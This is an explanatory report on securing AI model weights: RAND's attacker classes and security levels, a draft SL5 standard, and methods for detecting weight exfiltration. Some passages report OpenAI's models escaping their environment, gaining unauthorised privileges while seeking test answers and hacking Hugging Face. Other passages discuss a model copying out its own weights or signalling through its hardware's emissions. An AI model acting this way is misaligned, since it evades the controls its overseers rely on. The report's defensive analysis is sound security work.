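RAND used the second row as its example when it announced the study, saying that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of exploiting a flaw in the machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state would have more than an 80% chance.

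Each of these percentages is the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only the security that every firm can easily get. If a vector exists to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the company has that defence too. RAND counts an attack as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several steps remain, so the percentages are not the chance of losing the weights. A theft that takes three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of working, has only a 34% chance of succeeding. But if ten groups each have a 20% chance of managing some step, the chance that at least one of them manages it is 89%.

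Against such a weakly protected company, an amateur scores 1 on 28 of the 38 vectors. A top-priority state operation scores 5 on 20 of them, including all five that work through people. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks protecting weights from the strongest adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. But criminals and insiders score 4 or 5 on 13 vectors, so a developer with basic security also faces a serious threat from people who don't work for a government.

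RAND counts eight vectors as infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its table actually contains nine:

- planting back doors in security products or standards
- model extraction
- side channels
- defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms
- breaking into tamper-resistant hardware
- armed break-in
- military takeover
- placing an agent as a job candidate
- gaining leverage over the company

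Most of these routes have little to do with ordinary hacking, so a company with excellent software security could still be vulnerable to nearly all of them.

### How reliable are the scores?

RAND first asked the experts for estimates, then showed them draft scores and invited corrections, and finally held workshops where they could argue in person. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the scores are a rough consensus, not a calculated average. RAND overruled an expert only when known cases contradicted the expert's claim, for example if the expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attackers that had already carried it out.

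The experts agreed most about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking, and generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger. They differed much more about OC4 and OC5, and about spying, supply chains and physical attacks. They disagreed especially about side channels and stockpiled zero-days. A stockpile matters because a defence that stops an attacker with two unknown flaws may be useless against one with fifty. China requires researchers to report zero-days to the state, and RAND expects the Chinese government to have most of those found in the country before anyone fixes them.

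Most of the experts agreed that nobody could be sure about the AI-specific vectors. Their assessments of model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND's table gives it a 2 for OC4 and doesn't show this disagreement.

Most of the 32 experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and only six were government national security staff, the group most likely to have seen the classified record. The scores for the strongest attackers may therefore depend on a few people's experience, which outsiders cannot check. The scores are also from 2024, so they may be outdated.

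RAND thinks the scores may well be too low. Some attack vectors are presumably still secret, and many state operations last for years before anyone finds them. Estimates of an attack's cost can also mislead, because a state that has already paid for its tools can reuse them cheaply. These are good points, but the scores could also be too high. RAND's historical examples are nearly all successes, so they show that a route exists but not how often attackers tried it and failed. Frontier developers presumably also have better security than the average company RAND had in mind.

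The ranking of the classes is more trustworthy than the percentages, because fairly large errors in the scores would not change it. RAND has since applied the same five classes to the theft of algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model, for which it lists 44 vectors. Reusing the classes provides a convenient common vocabulary, but it doesn't test whether the original scores were right.

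### What is known to have happened

We can learn little about any of these attackers from the two known leaks of leading models. Meta was giving its first Llama model to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely", as Nevo put it to Rodriguez and Harris, and planned to publish it anyway. Mistral's model leaked when an employee of one of its customers posted it on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive jokingly suggested that the post credit the company. Neither company had treated the weights as a secret worth much effort to keep, and Nevo doesn't regard either leak as the kind of event his study is about.

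There is no public record of anyone stealing closed weights that a developer was seriously trying to protect. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, though they note other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email. No theft of such weights seems to have become public in 2026 either. In March, a default setting in Anthropic's publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). These included draft blog posts about an unreleased model, but not the model itself.

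How reassuring this is depends on how likely a theft is to come to light. A developer whose weights have been copied still has them, so it may not notice the theft, and if it does, it may prefer to keep quiet. A government that stole the model for its own use would also have good reason to keep the theft secret. Both of the known leaks became public because somebody posted the weights online.

Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that a state has or hasn't stolen closed weights, and that such a theft would have a one in five chance of becoming public. Hearing of none should lower your estimate only from 50% to 44%:

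(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

If the thief were instead a criminal who would try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and nine in ten such thefts became public, the same lack of public reports should lower your estimate to about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the lack of reports is decent evidence against thefts that usually become public and very weak evidence against thefts that usually stay secret. Unfortunately, the attackers most capable of stealing weights are also the most likely to keep the theft secret.

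### Does AI move attackers up a class?

RAND classifies attackers by skill, labour, time and money, and AI can supply some of the skill and labour. In 2024 RAND suspected that tailored phishing would be among the first attacks that AI improved. It marked seven attack vectors as liable to change very rapidly: the five AI-specific ones, social engineering and password guessing. It did not mark zero-day discovery, where AI has since made striking progress.

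UK AISI's simulations showed that models could take over an undefended network, and the Hugging Face incident showed comparable skill against real systems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack*, the models found a zero-day in the software that controlled their network access, then moved through OpenAI's research environment to a machine with an internet connection. In one instance, a model then combined stolen credentials with further zero-days to find a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers. RAND's table gives an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day, and a crime syndicate (OC3) 60% to 80%. One incident cannot establish a success rate, but RAND expected this sort of work from OC3.

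Security experts quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* took the incident as a stark warning about AI agents, but it doesn't show that every amateur with a chatbot now belongs in OC3. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, one of the models was unreleased, and the models used a lot of computing power to find their way out. An amateur with $1,000 would need to jailbreak a public model of similar ability or find an open-weight one, and then pay for enough computing to run it.

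AI also helps much less with a state's other advantages. A model can draft a persuasive letter to a disgruntled employee, but it can't give a gang legal immunity, control of a telephone network or a trained agent to send to a job interview. So AI probably narrows the gap between amateurs and organised criminals more than the gap between criminals and intelligence services. It could still make attackers more dangerous without moving them up a class. RAND's scores are for one operation, and a hacker who can launch a hundred attempts with little effort may succeed even if each one is unlikely to work.

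Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face's own AI agents helped its staff detect and shut down the intrusion. But when the company began to reconstruct the attack, it had to use open models because proprietary ones refused its cyber-related requests.

### The model as an insider

Developers now let models work inside their own systems, sometimes with permissions like an employee's. Such a model might copy its own weights out, either because training gave it goals its developer didn't intend or because an outsider gave it malicious instructions. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which examines how a developer could argue that a model is not covertly working against it, therefore includes "human and AI insiders" among the adversaries that security must defend against.

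RAND's typical insider has extensive access but few resources and little hacking skill. A model could have both access and skill, so it is hard to place on RAND's scale. OpenAI's models gained unauthorized privileges inside OpenAI while looking for test answers, not weights. A model might need to do the same to copy its own weights out.

Nevo's calculation about 50 employees assumes that they decide separately, but 50 copies of one model have the same weights and will tend to behave alike. If the copies always did the same thing, and the developer was 98% sure of the model, the chance of no leak would be 98%, compared with 36% for the employees. In the other 2% of cases, all 50 would steal the weights. Real copies don't always act alike. When OpenAI's agents recognised that their actions were unauthorised, some withdrew and others carried on. Any copy that did get out would still need machines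 with enough memory to run it, so it would have to rent them, break into them or find a human accomplice.

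## What protection does each class of attacker call for?

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each should withstand the class of attack with the same number, so SL2 should stop a capable hacker with $10,000 to spend, and SL3 a crime syndicate or a disloyal employee. For each level, RAND and its experts drew up a benchmark, a list of the measures they considered the minimum. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also has everything in SL1 and SL2.

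| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and isolation | Encrypted, mostly in a commercial cloud | Only on servers | A few central copies on dedicated machines | Isolated, with few connections | A fully disconnected network, except for serving customers |
| Physical security | The cloud provider's guards | Authorised people only, visitors logged | Two locked doors or checkpoints, hourly sweeps | No devices near the machines | Supervision for everyone who enters |
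| Interfaces to the weights | No special limits | Hardware key and internal network | Only interfaces that resist copying | Specialised hardware for every external link | Hardly any external links |
| Staff | Access by role | Relevant development team | Caps on numbers, two-person approval, vetting | Integrity tests | Personal protection for key people |
| Supply chain | Check software's reputation | Review suppliers' security | Suppliers as secure as the company | Audited hardware, approved software only | In-house or extremely reliable suppliers |
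| Monitoring | Access log | Log that nobody can edit | Automatic alerts and human spot checks | Logs protected by hardware | Active search for unknown flaws |
| Independent layers of defence | – | – | 2 | 4 | 8 |

RAND says that systems at the first four security levels can "likely" thwart the attacks they are meant for, but that this claim is only plausible for SL5, the highest level.

### The five levels

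SL1 resembles the security of a well-run small firm and reliably stops only the most trivial attackers. The company rents servers from a large cloud provider, asks staff for a second proof of identity when they log in, and installs software updates within about two weeks. Its security team may be one person. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy standard security products, because anything they build themselves is more likely to add flaws than to remove them.

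A company at SL2 applies ordinary security measures thoroughly. Nobody keeps weights on a laptop, and staff log in with a physical security key, which is much harder to steal than a password. The security team sends employees fake phishing messages to see who needs more training, and an accredited outside firm tries to break in before the company considers the system secure. But SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders, even though RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a company at this level.

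At SL3, the company assumes that the attacker is already inside or knows about a flaw that nobody has fixed. It therefore reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. It also scrutinises everything it buys, including the air conditioning. Thieves got into the American retailer Target through its heating and cooling system and exposed the financial details of 110 million customers. The security team needs at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is more, so a company of 3,000 would need 150.

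A state agency may know of enough undisclosed flaws to get past any software defense, so at SL4 the company builds its critical protections into hardware. These include physical limits on how fast data can leave and chips that keep the weights encrypted during use. The company also vets its investors, because a foreign state might buy influence over it. The security team must be able to refuse when other departments want to compromise on security.

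SL5 resembles the way governments protect their most sensitive intelligence. Apart from the copies that serve customers, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, and even people with permission to enter the room cannot carry much data out. Security takes priority over keeping the system running, so staff are not allowed to plug in an outside device even to diagnose a critical fault.

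If a company has SL4 software security but only SL2 staff vetting, an attacker can still easily steal the weights by bribing an engineer, because many routes to the weights bypass software.

### How the main measures work

The rules on copying the weights are much stricter at SL3 than at SL2. At SL2, researchers may still copy the weights to another server, provided the company can find the copy and apply the same rules to it. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that it doesn't share with other organisations or use for less secure work. Each additional full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, and RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies.

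Nevo's arithmetic about leaks shows the value of requiring two people. Suppose the company is 98% sure of each of those 20 people, and their loyalties are independent. There is still a 33% chance that at least one of them is disloyal. If every copy takes two people, a thief needs an accomplice, and the chance that at least two of the 20 are disloyal is much lower:

1 − 0.98^20 − (20 × 0.02 × 0.98^19) ≈ 6%

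Two insiders planning a theft together would also have to find each other. At SL3, any change to sensitive code also needs two people's approval. RAND stresses that nobody must be able to bypass this rule, for example by using a feature that forces a change through. The rule also achieves little if the second person approves whatever a colleague sends.

Most researchers need to use the weights but not to read them, so SL3 gives them interfaces that make copying hard. RAND offers three:

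- **Approved functions.** The security team certifies a short list of operations, such as running the model on an input and returning the result. It has to review them carefully. A function that returns one weight looks harmless, but someone could run it a trillion times.
- **A server with a capped output.** Up to 100 people may run any code they like on the weights, but only a trickle of data can come out.
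- **An isolated room.** Up to 50 people may work freely on a computer with no network connection and no working ports. Nobody may bring storage devices in or out, and RAND assumes that people can't carry much away on paper or in their heads.

The experts disagreed sharply about these numbers. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is limited to the low tens of people, while others thought such a strict limit was unnecessary or unworkable. The interfaces make this disagreement less important, because someone who can use the weights only through an approved function is much less dangerous than someone who can copy the file.

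Vetting and insider programmes deal with the people who remain. At SL3, the company checks the background of every employee and rescreens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems every six months. It teaches staff to recognise and report approaches from spies, and can test them with fake ones. RAND cites a US Defense Department report that found people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data. This supports encouraging colleagues to speak up, but it also suggests that nobody noticed anything in most cases, and the figure leaves out thieves who were never caught.

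The company also looks for signs of tampering. It keeps a protected reference copy, known as a gold image, of all software that matters to the weights' security, and frequently compares the software in use with it. It may also leave a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has reason to use, so that anyone who opens the file sets off an alarm. Many experts told RAND, however, that such traps don't work.

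Finally, SL3 and above require independent layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. If a top state operation had a 70% chance of getting through any one layer, its chance of getting through all of them would be 49% with the two layers of SL3, 24% with the four of SL4 and 6% with the eight of SL5. These figures are invented, and they assume that the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, an attacker only has to compromise that administrator.

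### From guidelines to lists of controls

RAND warned in 2024 that its benchmarks were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They were meant to inform a security team's decisions and would need correcting over time. This caution was reasonable, because a company that follows a fixed list may neglect dangers specific to its own systems. But a company can also follow a loose framework faithfully and still be insecure. Many of the benchmarks' entries are also too vague to check. For example, "increased guarding" doesn't specify how many guards to add.

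RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, describes one level in much more detail. It contains 262 controls, which are individual requirements that a company can meet or fail. The researchers adapted them from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) Special Publication 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. The controls address 31 routes of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. In 2024, RAND gave criminals and insiders a better than 60% chance of success on only 13 routes, so it has presumably either lowered the bar for "highly feasible" or judged the attackers more capable.

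RAND intends companies to phase in the controls within six to twelve months, which means adding five controls a week even if they take the full year. Large technology companies will already have many of them, though, as the experts pointed out in 2024 about the lower levels in general.

Adapting an existing catalogue saves a lot of work. Many entries in the NIST catalogue contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, the entry on dual authorisation requires two people to approve certain commands but lets the organisation decide which ones. An overlay, which is a set of additions for a particular use, can fill that blank with operations on model weights. Companies that already follow the catalogue then need to learn only the additions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends this approach until there is a standard specifically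 for AI data centres.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, describes such a standard. It would begin with current best practice and advance in phases to protection against capable states. Governments could write it into their purchasing and export rules, and companies could use it to show insurers and investors how secure they are.

US officials are at least considering the idea. In July 2026 NIST (2026) held a workshop on the security of AI data centres, with talks on RAND's SL3 controls and a draft standard for SL5. The programme also included a framework for a data-centre standard from CAISI, the government body that tests models with Anthropic.

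### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft that sets out 43 controls in 10 families. It comes from a nonprofit task force of AI developers' security staff, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and former officials. Contributors include the heads of security at OpenAI, the deputy head of security at Anthropic, and former security chiefs at Google and its AI laboratory, though they do not necessarily endorse the contents. The draft is version 0.1, dated March 2026 and published in May.

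Thiergart and colleagues list far fewer controls than RAND's SL3 report does because they leave out most of what SL5 would need. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so they began with buildings, chips and trusted staff, which take years to put in place. A company would add these controls to those the US government already requires for systems holding secret information.

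The design centres on weight enclaves, isolated groups of machines that hold the most sensitive models. Any work that uses the weights directly, such as training or running the model, happens inside an enclave. Each enclave sits within a larger network that also has no outside connections, where staff and AI models do the rest of the research. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run in an enclave. A hardware limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if every other defence fails.

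Each enclave must fit inside a single building and have no direct network link to another enclave. A company that needs to move more data than the limit allows must carry it on encrypted drives. This would be a serious problem for developers that train one model across several sites, because the sites must exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates once a day by courier, but call this speculative and ask for better ideas.

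The construction rules come from the American intelligence agencies' standard for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, without windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Motion sensors cover the inside. If protected material is outside locked containers, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

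The draft also requires the rooms to have shielding, a filtered power supply and no wireless devices, so that information doesn't leak through side channels such as radio waves and changes in power use. Racks that hold the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might one day deliberately vary its machines' emissions to send messages out.

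Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. If a spy agency has hidden a back door in one device, or found a flaw in it, the other should still protect the data. If each device had a 1% chance of such a weakness, and the weaknesses were independent, the chance that both had one would be 0.01%. The benefit would be much smaller if both devices used the same chip or software. Even with both devices, Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether a long-distance connection can be made safe from the most capable states.

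Secure chips take the longest to obtain. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect their own memory from the host computer, refuse to run unsigned code, and resist being physically opened. No commercial chip does all of this yet. A manufacturer has to include these features before it finalises the design, so a developer that asks for them once the chip is on sale is years too late. When the chips arrive, the developer should test a sample to confirm that the features work, and use X-rays and electrical tests to check critical hardware for tampering.

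The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels by how close each comes to the weights. Everyone fills in a questionnaire modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. Staff must also report foreign contacts from the third level, give notice of travel from the fourth, and accept restrictions on later jobs at the fifth. The company rescreens people at the top level every 13 months. RAND suggested rescreening every six months for SL3, but the draft also calls for intensive monitoring between screenings.

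### Protecting the training process

RAND's security levels measure resistance to theft, so a company could reach a high level and still train a sabotaged model. An attacker could tamper with the training data, the code, the build systems or the saved weights. Many of the measures against theft also help against tampering, which Thiergart and colleagues include among the threats they want to stop.

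Training data is hard to protect by isolation because it has to come from outside. Under the SL5 draft, all outside data goes first to a staging area that is physically separate from the company's internal systems. Software checks the data for attempts to corrupt a model, and people review all or a sample of what it flags. The company records which version of the software checked each batch so it can recheck the data when detection improves.

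Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available detection methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and that fixing this will take breakthroughs. The contractor in the earlier example, who wanted a model to write insecure code for one bank, could use documents that each look like ordinary programming advice. If the software flags none of them, they go into training without anyone reading them. A later check might find them, but by then the company would have to worry about every model trained on that data.

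Code poses a similar problem, because most organisations' software consists largely of code written by others. RAND cites a back door discovered in a common Linux tool in 2024, which the maintainer of an open-source project had unknowingly incorporated. Two-person approval helps protect the company's own code, and an inventory of outside software helps the company find a bad component quickly.

An attacker who gets into a build system, which turns source code into a running program, can still fool reviewers by tampering with the program while leaving the source code they approved unchanged. RAND lists build systems and stores of finished programs among the targets of supply chain attacks. At SL4, it requires all software to meet a standard that lets the company verify where a program came from and how it was built. The SL5 draft goes further by having the chips themselves run only code with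 a valid signature. But several permitted operations, run in a particular order, may still leak data that none of them would leak alone.

Training software saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which are easy to overlook because they are made automatically. Each is a complete set of weights and deserves the same protection as the finished model. To detect tampering, a company can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, when it saves a checkpoint and check it when it loads the file again. A hash can't detect tampering while training is under way, because the weights are supposed to change and there is no correct version to compare them with. During that time, the company has to rely on its protection of the data, the code and the machines.

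The ideas behind a model need different protection from its weights. A limit on outbound data that would make a terabyte of weights take years to steal might let a few pages of code through in a second, and a researcher can remember a good idea without writing it down. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* therefore makes compartmentalisation its central principle, telling people only what they need for their own part of the work. It proposes five security levels for ideas too, with more isolation and stricter staff checks at the higher levels.

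### One experiment at three levels

To learn which parts of a model become active when it lies, a researcher needs to run the model on thousands of questions and record its internal activity.

At SL2, a researcher logs in with her security key and loads the weights on a research server. She writes and runs whatever code she likes, then changes it and tries again a few minutes later. If the server is too slow, she can copy the weights to another one that meets the same rules. The system records everything she does. If she were dishonest, that record might help to convict her, but she could well have sent the weights to somebody before anyone read the record.

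At SL3, she can no longer read the weights directly. The approved functions may return only the model's final output, which is useless to her, so she would have to persuade the security team to certify a new one. She could instead apply to be one of the 100 people allowed on the capped server. There she could run her own code, but she would have to summarise the recordings on the server because they are too big to take out. As a last resort, she could work in the isolated room. Whichever route she takes, she may need new tools, because RAND notes that much of the popular software for studying a model's internals requires full access to the weights.

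At SL5, under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, an engineer works in a shielded room with no phone or internet. She writes her code on the larger isolated network, where she can try it on a less sensitive model. The code must then be tested and signed before it runs in the weight enclave. The draft bans interactive programming inside enclaves, so she has to correct any mistake outside and repeat the process.

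If the experiment takes ten attempts of half an hour each, she could finish it in a long afternoon at SL2. If testing and signing added four hours to each attempt, all ten would take 45 hours, more than a working week. She could avoid many of those attempts by rehearsing on the less sensitive model, but only if the two models behave alike.

A researcher may also need an escort to use the isolated network. The draft puts every access point to that network inside a protected room, and allows only people with the highest internal clearance to be there unescorted. That clearance is meant for custodians of the weights. Read literally, the draft requires the company either to give this clearance to most of its researchers, which weakens it, or to pay custodians to accompany them all day. Thiergart and colleagues presumably don't intend either, and a later version should probably fix this.

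### Could a company reach SL5 on its own?

The experts who advised RAND in 2024 largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed about what was even possible at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The most contentious measures were the ones that would most reduce productivity and openness. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

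RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities and says that companies or governments could build them now with proven technologies. This is compatible with RAND's seemingly opposite claim from two years earlier, because the new claim is much narrower. The facilities would only run already-trained models, and they would have fixed software, few connections and tightly restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions rule out many other uses.

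An AI company, by contrast, changes its software constantly and sells to anyone with an internet connection. In 2024 RAND said that serving customers at SL5 would need more research, and the network in the SL5 draft has no public service. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer whose models can do most of its AI research. They expect such a model to be worth more for the company's own work than as a product, which would make it easier to keep off the internet. A company that still depended on selling access to its best model would lose much of its income if it followed this plan.

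Staff are the hardest part for a company to manage alone. RAND rates bribery and other methods that work through people among the most reliable for a top-priority state operation, but a private employer can check only the records it may lawfully see. Privacy laws in American states such as California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can watch employees. Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest approximation of government clearances that is feasible for a private company. They leave open whether it is strong enough, or whether companies will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. They also suggest that companies use government-grade encryption devices and trusted chip factories if officials allow it.

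Government clearances don't guarantee protection from spies either, as the cases of Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen show. Hanssen did enormous damage inside the FBI. Government help would improve a company's chances of catching spies, but the company should still assume that some will get through and design its interfaces and approval rules accordingly.

Several proposals would involve the state sooner. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the think tank IFP, calls for a national effort to reach that level. IAPS wants governments to pay for research that companies have neglected, such as making AI chips leak fewer signals and securing the supply of hardware. This seems a sensible use of public money, because every developer would benefit from a safer chip but no single developer has enough reason to pay for it.

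Much of the burden of high security would be lost time rather than spending. A developer that slows its research while its rivals don't may fall behind, which would make a rival's model the more valuable one to steal. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that isolating a suspect part of a data centre during a security incident wastes computing time, which gives managers a reason to hesitate. It also says that monitoring methods designed for ordinary offices may not cope with the amount of data that AI systems move.

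The task force proposes that developers prepare for SL5 now and accept most of the inconvenience later. A developer would put up the buildings, order the chips and vet the staff in advance, then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding that it needed to. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said the aim was to make such a switch possible within three years. This is a reasonable compromise between speed and safety, but it relies on the company recognising the danger at least six months early, and a developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to put off the decision.

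The schedule is tight in any case. The earliest Thiergart and colleagues hope to see SL5 available is 2028, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by then. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 task force, is more pessimistic. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it says it thinks that on the present course AI will probably be automating AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

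## Can copied weights be stopped from leaving the data centre?

Most of RAND's measures are meant to keep attackers away from the weights. If they fail and an intruder copies the file, the developer can still try to stop the copy from leaving the data centre. The size of the weights helps, because terabytes take time to send over a network. But a company that sells access to its model has to send data out all day, and an intruder may be able to hide pieces of the weights in that traffic.

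*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest in similar terms. It adds that predictability helps the defender, because a machine that serves a language model should do little except multiply matrices and send out text.

### How long would a theft take?

If the file has size S, and an intruder can send it out at a rate R without anybody noticing, the theft takes

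T = S/R

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, it takes 80,000 seconds to leave, or about 22 hours. At 1 megabyte a second, it takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. A lower limit gives the defender more time but leaves less room for legitimate traffic, as these figures show for text at about 4 bytes per token:

| Outward rate | Time to remove 1 terabyte | Text the same rate can carry per day |
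|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 270 billion tokens |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 22 billion tokens |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 2.2 billion tokens |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 220 million tokens |

A slow theft gives staff more time to notice it. Suppose they have a 2% chance of detecting the intruder each day (an invented figure). A theft that takes 11.6 days would then go unnoticed about 79% of the time, and one that takes 116 days about 10% of the time. Rinberg and colleagues also point out that a model may no longer be valuable by the time a thief has spent months or years collecting it. This is true of its commercial value, but a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better one comes out.

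*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compressing model weights shortens the time it takes to steal them. Developers should therefore set their limits with a wide margin.

The bigger problem is the public service, because the developer can't set the outbound limit below what its customers need. If the service produces a trillion tokens a day at about 4 bytes each, it sends out 4 terabytes a day, four times the size of the one-terabyte model. An intruder who could use all of that capacity would need six hours to remove the model, and one who could use only 1% of it would need 25 days. An outbound limit is therefore a strong defence only for a model that few people use.

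### Limits at a physical boundary

An intruder with administrator privileges may be able to switch off a software-only limit on outgoing data, so the SL5 draft puts its limit in hardware. Thiergart and colleagues say this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. They have not yet decided how low the limit should be, since that depends on the model's size and on who might want to steal the model.

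They suggest several ways to work within a low limit. The developer can keep work that needs a lot of data inside the boundary and send out only the results. It can remove a model's written reasoning from its answers. The most capable model could also write an experiment plan for less capable models outside the boundary to carry out.

A limit of 10 kilobytes a second, shared among 1,000 researchers, would give each of them about 220,000 tokens a day. That is roughly 160,000 words, more than most people could read in a day. AI agents would use up the allowance much faster. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens for a single attempt at its simulated network attack, so agents would have to do most of their work inside the boundary.

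The limit must also apply to the total traffic through all exits. One server limited to 1 megabyte a second would take 11.6 days to send out a terabyte, but 10,000 servers working together could do it in 100 seconds. Nobody could react in time, so the combined limit has to work automatically.

Separating training from serving lets the developer set a different limit on outbound data for each. A site that only trains models has little reason to send data out, so its limit can be very low. The serving site needs a high limit, but it holds only released models, so an intruder there might steal the current model but wouldn't find its unreleased successor. When the developer releases a new model, staff have to move terabytes from the training site to the serving site, which they can do on encrypted drives. However, the released model may itself be dangerous, and separation doesn't protect it once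 it is on the serving site.

Limits on outbound data also don't protect anything small. If an encrypted backup of the weights is stored outside the boundary, a thief who has the backup needs only the decryption key, which is tiny. Backup keys should therefore stay in hardware that does not export them.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025, describes how the company already takes advantage of the weights' large size by limiting the rate of outgoing traffic. Its security systems can block traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. To set up the limits, staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's internal systems, which also improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks.

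In 2025 Anthropic expected that, over time, the limits would become low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. It presented these measures as protection against non-state attackers. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog analysis, says that models' hacking ability had since driven changes throughout the company's risk reporting, including its appendix on weight security. This suggests that Anthropic has revisited weight security, but it doesn't show that the limits are now as low as the company had hoped.

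### Checking that the answers are genuine

A popular service can't have a very low limit on outbound data, so the developer also needs a way to detect weights hidden in its traffic. Simple filters can catch crude attempts, such as an answer full of numbers, but not data hidden in ordinary-looking text. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model would have produced the answers its server sends out.

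This is possible because a language model's answers are mostly reproducible. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, the server should pick the same tokens again, though tiny rounding differences between runs occasionally change one. When the researchers gave OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, only one continuation appeared at about 95% of the points in its answers. For a Llama model on their own machines, the figure was 99.8%.

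The check works as follows:

1. A gateway between the model's server and the public records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate server picks some of these records at random and runs a trusted copy of the model on them.
3. It flags any token that the model was very unlikely to have chosen with that seed, even allowing for rounding.
4. Security staff investigate users or machines with too many flagged tokens.

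An intruder who hides data in the model's answers will usually choose tokens that the trusted copy would not have chosen. Data can stay hidden only where rounding makes more than one token plausible, so the researchers can calculate an upper limit on how much could get through.

Checking an answer takes much less computation than writing it, because the model can process all the answer's tokens at once. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that checking is typically three to five times as efficient as writing for short texts. The developer also doesn't need to check every answer. If 1% of answers contained hidden data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 12,460 would have the same chance of including at least 100.

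The team tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, the check limited an intruder to less than 0.5% of the data they could otherwise have sent. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out a terabyte a day, this would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200. The researchers expect a real intruder to send less, since 0.5% is the upper limit for any method of hiding data.

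The result looks less reassuring for a very large service. If 0.5% of 4 terabytes a day could still get through, an intruder could take 20 gigabytes a day, or a one-terabyte model in 50 days. That is much slower than six hours, but staff would still need to catch the intruder by other means within a few weeks.

False alarms could also be a serious burden. The paper's abstract gives the rate as below 0.01, or 1%, while the body gives 0.01%. If the check wrongly flags 0.01% of genuine tokens, about 5% of 500-token answers will contain at least one false alarm. At 1%, nearly all will. Staff therefore can't investigate every flagged token and have to look for unusually many flags from one user or machine. Rinberg and colleagues leave the developer to choose how to group the flags, because nobody knows in advance how a thief would spread the data.

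The calculated ceiling also depends on several assumptions:

- The checking server is honest, although the intruder controls the server that writes the answers.
- The logs are complete, and nobody can alter them unnoticed.
- The intruder can't predict which answers the developer will check.
- The intruder can't influence the random numbers used to write the answers.
- Nothing leaves except answers to recorded requests, so there are no side channels.

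The first of these is the hardest to accept, because an attacker who has broken into the serving machines may well also reach the checking machine. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running it on separate hardware, under separate staff, and perhaps almost entirely disconnected. Disconnecting the checking server is more practical than disconnecting the public service, because it can work slowly and needs to send out very little.

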